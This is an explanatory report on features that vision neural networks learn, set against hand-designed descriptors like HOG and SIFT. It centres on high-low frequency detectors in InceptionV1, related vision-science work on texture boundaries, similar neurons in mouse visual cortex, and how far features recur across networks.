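# Features that vision networks learned and no designer anticipated

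## What did designers build into vision systems by hand, and why did they object to learned features?

Computer vision is the branch of engineering concerned with programs that extract information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are, and what sort of scene it shows. For most of the field's history, engineers chose which edges, textures and shapes a program would measure, and the computer learned from examples only how much each measurement should count towards each category. Since 2012, most of the field has instead used neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers supply a large set of images labelled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs fit those answers. The network's intermediate measurements result from this adjustment, and nobody specifies them.

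A feature is a property of the input that some part of a network responds to. Researchers have found many features in trained networks that engineers had used for decades, and some that were on no earlier list, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture borders a smooth area. These discoveries bear on the opacity objection, an old complaint that people should not rely on a learned system, or can learn nothing from it, because nobody can state the grounds for its outputs.

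Whether the discoveries strengthen that complaint depends on which of four properties a feature has. A feature is unanticipated if it is missing from the designed vocabulary, the set of features and concepts that people wrote down before training. It is unnamed if it has no established short word, though a phrase or sentence may describe it well. It is inexpressible if no description anyone has given captures it. It is imperceptible if the network uses it but people who look at the image cannot see it. People can easily end up talking about a merely unanticipated feature as if it were inexpressible.

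### Images, filters and networks

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, low for dark and high for bright. A colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights. To apply a filter, a program lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter one pixel and repeats.

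One of the simplest filters has just three weights: −1, 0 and 1. Take a row of six pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80

The filter gives (−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 10) = 0 when centred on the second pixel and −10 + 0 + 80 = 70 when centred on the third. The fourth pixel also gives 70 and the fifth gives 0, so the output is 0, 70, 70, 0. The output is zero in flat areas and large at the boundary. A row that ran from bright to dark would produce −70 at the boundary. When applied along every row of an image, the filter detects vertical edges, and the same weights arranged in a column detect horizontal ones.

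A convolutional network, the main type of vision network in the 2010s, consists of many such filters in layers. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, break each stage into three operations. First a bank of filters runs over the input, and each filter's results form a new grid, a feature map. In symbols, output map *j* is

y_j = b_j + Σ_i k_ij ∗ x_i

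where the x_i are the incoming maps, k_ij is the filter that connects map *i* to map *j*, the star stands for the sliding multiplication just described, and b_j is an adjustable constant. Next comes a non-linearity, a fixed rule that changes each number separately. A common one is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; with this rule the edge filter above would respond to dark-to-bright boundaries and ignore bright-to-dark ones. Last, pooling replaces each small neighbourhood of a map with its average or its maximum, so that a slight shift of the image makes little difference.

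In this report, a neuron, or unit, is one channel of a layer, meaning one output map together with the filters that produce it. Its activation is its value at a given image position. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) instead counts every position as a separate neuron. It therefore reports 650,000 neurons for the network that persuaded the field to adopt learned features, although that network has only 96 filters in its first layer and a few hundred in each later convolutional layer. Filters after the first layer take in the maps of the layer below instead of pixels, so a neuron in the second layer can respond to an arrangement of edges, and a neuron in a higher layer can respond to a combination of such arrangements.

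Training adjusts the network's weights, which start at random values. The program feeds in a batch of labelled images, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and uses backpropagation to compute how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The designers don't specify features for the network to detect, such as edges, fur or wheels. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used batches of 128 images and made about 90 passes through a set of 1.2 million, which took five to six days on two graphics cards and set the values of 60 million parameters.

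Researchers can seldom tell from a neuron's weights what it responds to, so they use other evidence. Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and alters its pixels step by step to raise a chosen neuron's activation. This produces a synthetic, often odd-looking picture of what activates the neuron most strongly. Top-activating images are the photographs in a large collection that produce the neuron's highest activations. They are easy to recognise, but viewers can fix on something the photographs happen to share that has no effect on the neuron. A tuning curve, borrowed from physiology, plots activation against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge, while the experimenter holds everything else constant. If the curve has a sharp peak at 45 degrees, the neuron is selective for diagonal edges.

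### The hand-built pipeline

In slides for a 2008 panel on shape representation, LeCun, who had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s, labelled image recognition from 1965 to 2008 "looking for features". His examples included edges, contours and two descriptors that dominated the 2000s, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients).

HOG first applies the three-weight filter above across and down the image. If the horizontal and vertical differences at a pixel are both 70, brightness changes fastest along a 45-degree diagonal, with a strength of √(70² + 70²), or about 99. The program divides the image into small square cells and adds up the strengths by angle within each cell. This gives a short histogram of how much near-vertical edge, diagonal edge and so on the cell contains. The program then rescales each histogram against those of neighbouring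 cells, so that a dim photograph and a bright one give similar numbers. Together, the histograms form the descriptor. SIFT does much the same for patches around distinctive points in the image and summarises each patch in 128 numbers. Both deliberately discard the exact position of an edge within its cell, because a wheel should still be recognisable after it moves by two pixels.

The descriptor then went to a trained classifier. In the simplest kind, each number in the descriptor has one weight for "car", and the program labels the image "car" if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Training adjusted only those weights and left the earlier steps unchanged. LeCun and colleagues pointed out that SIFT and HOG have the same components as a stage of a convolutional network, namely filters, a non-linearity and pooling. Designers chose the filters in SIFT and HOG, whereas a convolutional network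 learns them in training.

Around 2009 some researchers listed attributes such as "striped", "furry" or "has wheels", trained a classifier for each one on labelled photographs, and then defined categories by their attributes. Such a system could in principle recognise a zebra without any training pictures of one, as long as someone had specified that zebras are striped and hoofed. Every attribute has a name by design, whereas the numbers in a HOG descriptor can only be described by phrases like "strength of edges near 40 degrees in the third cell from the left". Unnamed features were therefore routine in vision systems well before features were learned, and no one minded because these descriptions were exact.

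### What the objectors said

The best-known statement of the objection is a second-hand one, in the preface Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote for their reprint. They recall that, four years earlier, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave "no insight into how to design a vision system". They add that most researchers at the time believed people had to design such a system carefully by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. The preface does not give the paper's title or quote a review, and the three wrote it after their side had won the argument.

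A likely candidate for the paper is *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012). Its date and subject fit, and LeCun is its last author. The system labels every pixel of a scene as road, building, sky and so on, using features that a convolutional network learned from raw pixels. It set records on three standard datasets while running about ten times faster than its competitors. If this was the rejected paper, poor results cannot have been the reviewers' reason, and their complaint about insight has to be taken at face value. LeCun certainly felt that his work was repeatedly refused. In his slides, LeCun (2013) labels some of his group's earlier work on feature learning "rejected by every conference", though this is better evidence of his frustration than of anyone's reasons for rejecting it.

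Much of the resistance was about performance, though, and it was reasonable. In a commentary printed with the reprint in Communications of the ACM, a researcher who counted himself among the sceptics writes that before 2012 the mainstream did not think networks could compete with its hand-designed features, and that he told Hinton only results on real-world datasets would persuade the field. LeCun's own figures supported the sceptics. On Caltech-101, a benchmark with 101 object categories and 30 training images for each, LeCun's *Can Robots Learn to See?* reported 29.0% correct for a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way and 64.6% for a system built on SIFT. Better non-linearities and preliminary training without labels brought the network up to 65.5%, level with SIFT. But LeCun and colleagues also found that the same architecture reached 62.9% with filters left at random values,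 so learning the features added less than three percentage points on that benchmark.

In his 2008 slides, he conceded that feature learning had not yet worked as well for objects as for handwriting, but he still argued for it: "We can design the first layer, but not the next layers!" Engineers had a good theory of edges but no comparable theory of what a program should compute from edges, and then from the results of that. The 2012 network supported his claim about the first layer. Its 96 learned filters there were mostly edge and stripe detectors at various angles and spacings, plus some coloured blobs. An engineer of the 1990s would have recognised nearly all of them, so anyone hoping to find unanticipated features would have to look in later layers.

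The same network settled the dispute over performance in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories and allowed each system five guesses per image. It missed the right label 15.3% of the time, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, missed it 26.2% of the time. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on additional images, but a single network trained without those images still had an error rate of 18.2%.

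The discomfort continued after deep networks had outperformed conventional algorithms. In a 2018 interview with Computer Vision News, the vision researcher Roy Davies recalled that the networks' success "was a shock" and that he and many other scientists disliked it because "you didn't really know how they were working".

### Three complaints under one name

Remarks like these mix together at least three complaints, and different evidence would answer each.

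The complaint in the preface is that learned features teach designers nothing, which would apply even to a network that never made a mistake. The interviewer in Computer Vision News attributes a version of it to another vision researcher, Nikos Paragios, who held that science progresses by understanding what one is doing and not by adding and adjusting layers. The complaint fails if someone can find a feature in a trained network that no engineer had thought of and describe it well enough for an engineer to build it by hand. The feature has to be new because one that engineers already had would teach them very little.

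A separate objection is that nobody can check a learned system's decisions. Davies comes close to it when he links the unreliability of 1990s networks to the fact that people did not know how they worked. In a 1991 experiment, Dean Pomerleau had trained a network to steer a Humvee. According to Scientific American, the vehicle drove well until it approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. No line of code explained the swerve, so back in the laboratory he set out to "open up the black box". To answer this objection, researchers need to explain the basis for the system's decisions accurately enough to predict where it will fail. The explanation may be a paragraph long, and the feature does not need a name.

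The concept complaint is that learned features rest on concepts people do not have. It is the most dramatic of the three complaints and has the least basis in this history. The reviewers, as the preface reports them, did not make it, and neither did Davies or the sceptic in *Communications of the ACM*. They said that they did not know how the networks worked, which could be true even if the networks used only familiar features such as edges and fur. Supporting the concept complaint would require finding features that people cannot put into words or cannot perceive, and in 2012 hardly anyone had looked for them.

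### Were the hand-built features any easier to read?

All three complaints imply a comparison with systems that people could understand. Carl Vondrick and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how well people could read HOG, in a project called HOGgles, for "HOG goggles". They started with a detector that had reported, with high confidence, a car in a stretch of open water. Vision researchers could not tell whether the features, the training images or the learning algorithm had caused the error.

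In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) turn a HOG descriptor back into a picture. They can't recover the original exactly, because HOG discards information and many images share one descriptor. Instead, they learned two matched dictionaries from a very large number of image patches, one of small pictures (U) and one of the corresponding HOG fragments (V). For each patch, the same small set of nonzero weights α had to rebuild both the patch, x ≈ Uα, and its descriptor, φ ≈ Vα. To invert a new descriptor, the program finds a few weights that reproduce it from V, then applies them to U to produce a blurry but recognisable image.

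Inverting the HOG descriptor of the water patch produced an image that looked like a car. Other confident mistakes also looked reasonable in the inverted images, though they were clearly wrong in the original photographs. The 2012 preprint *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* concluded that "the features are to blame", since a better classifier or more data could not recover distinctions that HOG had already discarded.

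The inverted pictures call for some caution because the inversion adds detail of its own. When Vondrick and colleagues trained it to produce colour, it coloured grass and sky correctly even though HOG contains no colour, because the dictionaries had captured what grass usually looks like. The car in the water could be partly a product of the same effect. A further experiment makes that less worrying. The team had people do the detector's job using only the inverted pictures, with 25 people judging each image window. They matched the detector on cars, did slightly better at detecting chairs and did slightly worse at detecting people. When shown the original photographs of the chair windows, they were almost perfect. The gap gives some measure of the information lost through HOG and the inversion together.

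The most telling result on the objection that learned features are opaque comes from a test of HOG, a hand-designed feature. Engineers had for years displayed HOG as a diagram of short black-and-white strokes. Vondrick and colleagues asked people to name the objects in 2,000 image windows from 20 categories, where guessing would get 5% right. Using the standard diagram, online workers named 19% correctly. MIT doctoral students in computer vision named 23% correctly and did not identify a single sheep or sofa. Online workers reached 38% with new pictures that the researchers reconstructed from the HOG features.

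One of the examples is a photograph of a man in a dark room. The background looks black to a viewer, but the inverted descriptor shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him, because HOG amplifies faint differences in brightness and disregards how dark the scene is overall. The detector therefore worked on edges that people could not see in the photograph. The feature was imperceptible but fully anticipated, because engineers had written its formula.

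Hand-built systems were therefore not much easier to check than learned ones. Their designers knew every step but could not explain why a system labeled water as a car until someone built a tool to inspect the features, much as Pomerleau had to do with his network. The hand-built systems did have an advantage on the design complaint. People had chosen each step of HOG for a reason, so they could tell from the diagnosis which reason had failed. HOG discarded fine detail to tolerate small shifts, and the loss outweighed the benefit. Vondrick and colleagues recommended work on features that keep more of that detail and more high-level information. They noted that the recent advances in object recognition had come from learning with richer features.

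## What are high-low frequency detectors, and how do they work?

High-low frequency detectors are neurons found a few layers into a trained vision network. They surprised researchers, unlike the edge and stripe filters in the first layer. Each detector responds where fine texture on one side of a small patch of the image meets a smooth or blurred area on the other. The name refers to spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies across an image. Feathers and printed text have a high spatial frequency because their brightness changes every few pixels, while an out-of-focus wall has a low one.

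*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2014. The researchers found them while working systematically through the network's early layers. All fifteen are in mixed3a, a layer of 256 neurons about a third of the way from input to output.

### What makes these neurons respond?

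The first evidence comes from feature visualization. For each detector, it produced an image with a busy pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. The procedure makes only changes that raise the neuron's activation, so unlike a set of photographs, the resulting image shows what causes the neuron to respond.

If two different patterns activate a neuron, synthetic pictures generated one at a time may all show the same one. Schubert and colleagues therefore generated pictures in batches and added a diversity term, an extra score that is higher when the pictures in a batch differ more from one another. Any unrelated pattern that also strongly activated the neuron should then have appeared in some of the pictures. Every picture kept the contrast between fine and smooth. The fine side also came out in greens and magentas. The team suspects that these colours are a side effect rather than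 part of the feature, since some of the neurons that feed the detectors respond slightly to them.

The second kind of evidence is a set of crops from ImageNet photographs that activated one detector, number 136, most strongly. Many show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others show the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the lettering of a watermark. The metal and the screen belong to one object, so the detector responds to a change of texture whether or not an object ends there.

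Schubert and colleagues looked only at the crops that activated each neuron most, so they may have missed other things it responds to moderately. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a later study of the same network, guards against this by sampling images from ten equal bands between zero and the highest activation.

Their third test fills part of that gap, because it records weak responses as well as strong ones. They drew artificial images with a fine wave pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together the detectors covered the full circle. Detectors for plain lines need to cover only 180 degrees, because a line looks the same after half a turn. Rotating these images by half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, so a detector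 that responded before the turn stops responding after it.

### How does the network compute the feature?

Schubert and colleagues considered two ways the network might produce a detector's response. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain neurons that respond to contrasts of texture at particular angles, and each detector might simply combine those that match its own angle. Alternatively, conv2d2 might measure only how fine or coarse the texture is at each point, and the detector might become sensitive to direction by treating the left and right sides of its input differently.

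The weights fit the second design better. In detector 110, most of the connections from conv2d2 are of two types. Some neurons have positive weights on the left of the patch and negative weights on the right, so their activity on the left raises the detector's activation and their activity on the right lowers it. Others have the opposite arrangement. The same two groups of neurons connect to every detector, with their weights arranged at different angles. One group responds to fine textures in general and the other to coarse or smooth ones.

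To check that the groups were more than an impression, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by multiplying short lists together. The table here holds the weight *w* from each earlier neuron *c*, at each position *p* in the patch, to each detector *d*. With two factors, the approximation is

w_d(c, p) ≈ h_c · s_d(p) + l_c · t_d(p)

The lists h and l give each earlier neuron's share in the first and second factor, respectively. They are the same for all detectors, and the method does not allow negative shares. The maps s and t differ between detectors and can be positive or negative at each position. Five neurons, with shares from 0.93 to 0.55, made up most of the first factor, and five others, with shares from 0.44 to 0.34, made up most of the second. Each factor is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons that can be treated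 as a single feature.

A factorization into two parts will return two parts whatever the data, so Schubert and colleagues tested the factors separately. They measured each factor's response to images that contained a single wave pattern, at many angles and with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. The angle had little effect on either factor's response. The first factor responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, as the team had predicted.

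The clean result might have come partly from InceptionV1's architecture. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the network passes its activations through a small set of intermediate channels, which closely resembles the factorization. However, the team found similar factors in other networks that lack this bottleneck. They also found one neuron that might have supported the other design, number 181 in conv2d2, which already responds to contrasts of texture. But its weights to detector 70 follow the pattern of an ordinary fine-texture neuron, so the detector does not seem to use neuron 181's built-in direction.

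A toy version with two positions, left and right, shows how the parts combine. Let H be the response of the high-frequency factor and L the response of the low-frequency factor. A detector for "fine on the left, smooth on the right" adds the responses that fit this description, subtracts those that contradict it and replaces any negative total with zero:

output = max(0, H_left + L_right − H_right − L_left)

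Suppose sharp texture gives H = 9 and L = 2, and a blurred area gives H = 1 and L = 7. Suppose also that when a texture loses contrast but stays fine, both responses drop by about half, to H = 4 and L = 1.

| Scene | H left | L left | H right | L right | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp object on the left, blur on the right | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Mirror image | 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 | −13 | 0 |
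| Sharp texture throughout | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur throughout | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp texture that fades to the right | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The last row shows one reason to use both factors. With the high-frequency factor alone, the fading texture would score 5, more than half the sharp object's 8. With both factors, it scores 4 against the object's 13, because a real change to a smooth area raises L on the right, while fading alone does not.

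This is HOG's three-weight edge filter, but the network applies it to maps of how fine the texture is, while engineers applied it to brightness. Schubert and colleagues noticed the resemblance in the real weights. The weights down each column roughly follow the pattern 1, 2, 1, as in the Sobel filter, a standard hand-designed edge detector that takes differences across an edge and averages along it.

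### What do later layers use it for?

The next layer, mixed3b, contains neurons that respond to the boundaries of objects. Schubert and colleagues ranked its neurons by the combined strength of their connections to the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect some kind of boundary. The others include neurons that respond to bumps, line-like and curve-like shapes, and textures.

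Neuron 345 in mixed3b, which responds to vertical object boundaries, receives strong positive weights from detectors for "fine on the left" and from detectors for "fine on the right". In the toy example, adding the outputs of the two opposite detectors gives 13 for both the original scene and its mirror image. The sum no longer shows the direction detected in mixed3a, which makes sense for a neuron that marks where an object ends regardless of which side the object is on. The neuron also takes input from detectors for ordinary edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

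Some connections are inhibitory. Neuron 314 responds to double boundaries, and high-low frequency detectors at certain angles lower its activation in parts of its patch. A change of texture there would indicate a break in a region that ought to be continuous.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the detectors, explains that such a signal would help a network trained on photographs find where objects end. A camera lens focuses at one distance, so anything well behind the subject is blurred. A sudden loss of fine detail is therefore a fair sign of the subject's edge, even where subject and background have the same colour and brightness.

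All of this evidence is about how the neurons are connected. Strong connections make it likely that the feature matters to the boundary neurons, but we can't tell from them how much the network's answers depend on it. Schubert and colleagues did not report switching the detectors off to see how much worse the network became at finding boundaries or naming objects.

### Had anyone thought of it before?

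Olah and colleagues write that the detectors "initially confused" them and call the feature one "that we didn't anticipate in advance". Schubert and colleagues would not have expected it either. Their surprise is good evidence of what a group of machine-learning researchers had in mind around 2020, but it doesn't show that nobody had written about such a feature, because vision scientists had been writing about the borders between textures for decades.

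Landy and Graham's *Visual Perception of Texture* introduces the problem with a photograph of overlapping zebras. Along the border between two animals, black sometimes meets white, white sometimes meets black, and black sometimes meets black. Average brightness and colour are the same on both sides, so a filter that compares brightness across the border cannot find it, yet people see a smooth, continuous outline.

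The usual explanation has three steps: filter, rectify and filter. Take a striped region next to a plain one of equal average brightness. A small filter tuned to the stripes gives values such as 5, −5, 5, −5 over the stripes and zeros over the plain area, so the average is zero on both sides. One form of rectifying drops the minus signs, which turns the first series into 5, 5, 5, 5. A second, much larger filter can now compare the two sides and find the border, which vision scientists call a second-order edge. According to Landy and Graham, vision scientists have applied this scheme so readily that it is nicknamed the "back pocket model". *Task-dependent contribution to edge-based versus region-based texture perception* still treats it as the widely accepted account. Convolutional networks apply the same steps, with max(0, x) as the rectifier, so InceptionV1 had the operations needed to detect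 second-order edges before its training began.

Landy and Graham also credit the psychologist Hans-Christoph Nothdurft with suggesting in 1985 that people find texture borders where a local property, such as orientation or scale (how fine or coarse the texture is), changes steeply. The general idea of a boundary between fine and coarse therefore existed 35 years before anyone described the neurons.

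Malik and Perona (1990), in *Preattentive texture discrimination with early vision mechanisms*, turned ideas of this kind into a program that could process any greyscale image. It applies 96 filters, covering twelve spatial frequencies, and separates the positive and negative parts of each result to give 192 maps. It then suppresses weak responses that lie close to strong ones. Last, it computes a texture gradient at each point:

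T(x, y) = max_i ‖∇(R_i ∗ G)(x, y)‖

R_i is the *i*th map after the suppression. The star and G stand for blurring the map over a wide area, and ∇ measures how steeply the blurred map changes and in which direction. The double bars keep only the steepness, and the program takes the largest value among all the maps. Malik and Perona used the result to predict how easily people would tell pairs of textures apart, and the predicted order agreed with two sets of measurements on human observers.

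Their program would mark the border between a sharp object and a blurred background, but not in the same way as the neurons in mixed3a. In the toy example, H changes by 8 and L by 5 between the sharp side and the blurred side. Malik and Perona's rule takes the larger change and returns 8, both for this border and for its mirror image. The high-low detector adds the changes to get 13 and gives 0 for the mirror image. The 1990 program would also respond to a border between vertical and horizontal stripes of equal fineness. The toy detector gives 0 there because H and L are the same on both sides. Malik and Perona suggested that the brain computes the gradient with wide filters that are positive on one side and negative on the other. Applying one of these filters to a fine-texture map would give half of a high-low frequency detector, but their final formula discards the sign of the result.

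Engineers came about as close. In 2004 Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, in *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries*, described a detector that draws a small circle around each pixel, cuts it in half at one of eight angles and compares the halves. For texture, it sorts the pixels in each half into a set of typical local patterns and counts them. If g_i and h_i are the two halves' counts for pattern *i*, the difference is

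χ²(g, h) = ½ Σ_i (g_i − h_i)² / (g_i + h_i)

Swapping g and h doesn't change this measure, so it also can't be used to tell which half is finer. But the overall design is very similar to what Schubert and colleagues found in mixed3b. Martin and colleagues combined differences in brightness, colour and texture to decide whether a boundary was present, and found that a simple weighted sum was good enough. They reported that a detector must treat texture explicitly to work on natural images.

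Two other earlier results come closer to high-low frequency detectors. Karklin and Lewicki (2002), in *A Model for Learning Variance Components of Natural Images*, fitted a statistical model to images, and it learned codes for properties such as the location, scale and texture of objects. So a program had already learned about fineness without anyone specifying it. *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, published in 2019, came close to predicting the detectors. It proposes that a model of how people see natural object boundaries may need second-stage filters sensitive to different combinations of features, since several cues can differ between the two sides. Fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other is one such combination, though the proposal was for future work and did not single it out.

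Research on depth perception gives a reason to record which side is finer, which the texture models did not. Brown and Weisstein (1988), in *A spatial frequency effect on perceived depth*, showed twelve people horizontal bars filled alternately with fine and coarse stripes and asked which bars looked closer. When the frequencies differed by a factor of four or more, people saw the coarse bars in front only 12 to 19% of the time. The fine bars still looked closer even when the images for the left and right eyes indicated the opposite. The effect did not hold for smaller differences, such as a factor of 2.5, where people saw the coarse bars in front slightly more than half the time.

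Stripes of different widths differ somewhat from blur, which Mather (1996) studied more directly in *Image blur as a pictorial depth cue*. He showed that blurring part of a picture creates an impression of depth without any other cue, and his experiments indicated that people use the blur at the border between a sharp and a blurred region to judge which is in front. In a later paper, *The use of image blur as a depth cue*, he calculated that blur in the human eye varies with distance in much the same way as the difference between the two eyes' views. Schubert and colleagues note that photographers call the look of an out-of-focus background *bokeh*.

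The detectors were unanticipated only in a narrow sense. People had already described the cue, its usefulness and the kind of computation that could extract it. But neither the 1990 program nor the 2004 detector contained a unit that adds fine texture on one side to smoothness on the other and responds to only one direction. That combination seems to have come from training. It is a smaller novelty than the researchers' surprise suggests, and they could make sense of the neurons once they had looked closely because every part was familiar.

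The feature has none of the other three properties. It had no established name, but it is now called a "high-low frequency detector", and one sentence can describe it to someone who has never heard the term. One line of arithmetic expresses its main behaviour. It is also perceptible. Anyone can see that a hummingbird is sharp and the foliage behind it is not, and the experiments on depth suggest that human vision uses the difference without conscious thought.

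High-low frequency detectors are a modest counterexample to the complaint that learned features teach designers nothing. Olah and colleagues offer them as "a small success" for the hope that studying networks will give people better concepts. A harder test is whether an engineer could build the feature from its description. Olah and colleagues built curve detectors, another family of neurons in InceptionV1, by setting all the weights by hand, and these behaved much like the learned ones. They say the same methods would work for high-low frequency detectors with some adjustment. Schubert and colleagues did not report such a reconstruction, but their account of the weights contains most of what an engineer would need for one.

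Schubert and colleagues had worried that tracing a network's weights might only explain features that people already find intuitive, but they conclude that the same tools can explain an unexpected feature. One family of neurons can show that this is possible but not that it is typical, because the team chose a case that had worked out, in an early layer only a few steps from the pixels. The same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues concluded that these share no subtle property that would explain the response.

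## Do other networks and animal brains arrive at the same features?

Most of the evidence about high-low frequency detectors comes from a single network, InceptionV1. Training starts from random weights, so one run can produce neurons that another would not. If separately trained networks repeatedly learn the same feature, the cause is probably the images or the task. Studying the feature could then teach engineers something about vision, and an explanation of it in one network would have a fair chance of holding for others.

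In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues report similar neurons in three more networks: InceptionV4, ResNetV2-50 and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In all four networks, the detectors lie between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Each detector is a single neuron, not a combination built to imitate the originals, and each network's detectors together cover the full circle of angles. The team also found similar fine-texture and coarse-texture components in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50.

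An AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes rather than objects, contains what the team calls candidate detectors for three directions. But all these systems are convolutional networks trained on photographs, and camera lenses blur backgrounds. The detectors could result as much from the architecture or the camera as from anything general about vision. Animals are a more independent test because nobody designed their visual systems or gave them labels.

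### Two-part cells in the mouse

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex that resemble the detectors. This area is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Textbooks describe two main types of neuron there. Simple cells respond to an edge at one angle and one position, and complex cells respond to an edge at one angle but still respond if the edge shifts slightly. Each neuron responds only to a patch of the visual field, called its receptive field.

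The team showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons through a microscope. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They tested this "digital twin" on 100 photographs not used in training. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for noise in the recordings, had a median of 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

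The twin allowed far more experiments than would be possible with a live mouse. For each neuron, the researchers first synthesized the image that most excited its twin, much as in feature visualization. They then synthesized 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while still producing at least 85% of the best image's response in the twin. To respond strongly, the neuron needs whatever stays constant across the 20 images, but it tolerates changes in the rest.

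They then showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight animals, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response that the best image did, somewhat below the twin's prediction. The team also made control images by changing the best image in random directions, keeping them closer to it than any of the varied images were. The controls produced only 55% of the varied images' response, so the neurons were not just responding to anything that looked roughly like the best image.

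For many neurons, the 20 images divided the receptive field into two parts. In the fixed part, every image had the same pattern in the same place. In the variable part, the texture stayed the same but its position shifted from image to image, like pieces cut from different spots on one roll of cloth.

Ding and colleagues used recordings from living mice to test this description against a simpler one, in which the neuron tolerates shifts everywhere in its receptive field. To test the simpler description, they filled the whole receptive field with random crops of a single texture. These images produced 31% of the response to the original varied images. Images that kept the fixed part and used texture crops only in the variable part produced 86%. Removing either part of the best image also lowered the response, to 74% without the fixed part and 33% without the variable part.

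The connection with spatial frequency depends more heavily on the twin. The team measured the detail in the two-part images synthesized for 1,200 randomly chosen neurons. For about 77% of the neurons the variable part was finer than the fixed part, and for about 5% it was coarser. Next they took photographs of birds with hand-marked outlines and filled the bird and the background with stripes of various widths and angles. They searched for the crop that each neuron's twin responded to most:

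| What differs across the boundary | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Stripe width (spatial frequency) only | 39.2% |
| Stripe angle only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |
| No boundary in the crop | 0.9% |

The search itself doesn't seem to favour boundaries. When the researchers ran it on simulated cells, 83.3% of simple cells and 75% of complex cells responded most to crops with a single set of stripes. In the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026), team member Alexander Ecker says the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The recordings support this for the synthesized images. But Ding and colleagues report the striped-bird test only in the twin, so the boundary preferences are still predictions about mice.

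The team notes the parallel with high-low frequency detectors, but the two kinds of neuron differ in several ways. The coarse side of an InceptionV1 detector responds to coarse or smooth areas in general, while a mouse neuron's fixed part responds only to a particular pattern in a particular place. The mouse neurons are also more selective about texture. When the team replaced one neuron's texture with another's, the response to the two-part images fell to 74%. In the twin, about a fifth of the neurons responded most to a boundary where only the angle changed, for which the simplified InceptionV1 detector would give zero output. Mice and networks seem to use the same cue, a sudden change in the fineness of texture, but their features are not the same.

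### How much do networks have in common?

The recurrence of one hand-picked feature says little about how often features recur in general. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, searched for matches without deciding beforehand what to look for. They used eight networks, including classifiers, networks trained without labels and image generators. A generator produced 1,600 images, the other networks processed them, and the team compared the neurons' activations by correlation:

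r(u, v) = (1/N) Σ_t [(u_t − μ_u)/σ_u] × [(v_t − μ_v)/σ_v]

Here u_t and v_t are the activations of two neurons at position *t*, and N is the total number of positions in all the images. The μs are the neurons' average activations and the σs are their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated. The team kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches.

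The method typically found about 50 shared concepts. Some were objects or parts, such as a fish or a hand, and others were contours, shading and skin tone. The method needs no labels, so it can find features missing from any designed vocabulary. But correlated neurons may not detect what they appear to detect. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, neurons that seemed to respond to tongues were active where the tongue would normally be.

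Larger networks have more matching neurons, but the matches make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues compared vision networks with up to five billion parameters (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, 2026). The number of matches grew roughly as x^α, where x is the number of neurons and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%.

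One proposed explanation for why only some neurons match across networks is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The most useful features each have a neuron almost entirely dedicated to them, so they are easy to match. The rest share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. If this is right, two networks could share many features but have few matching neurons, and researchers should compare directions as well as individual neurons.

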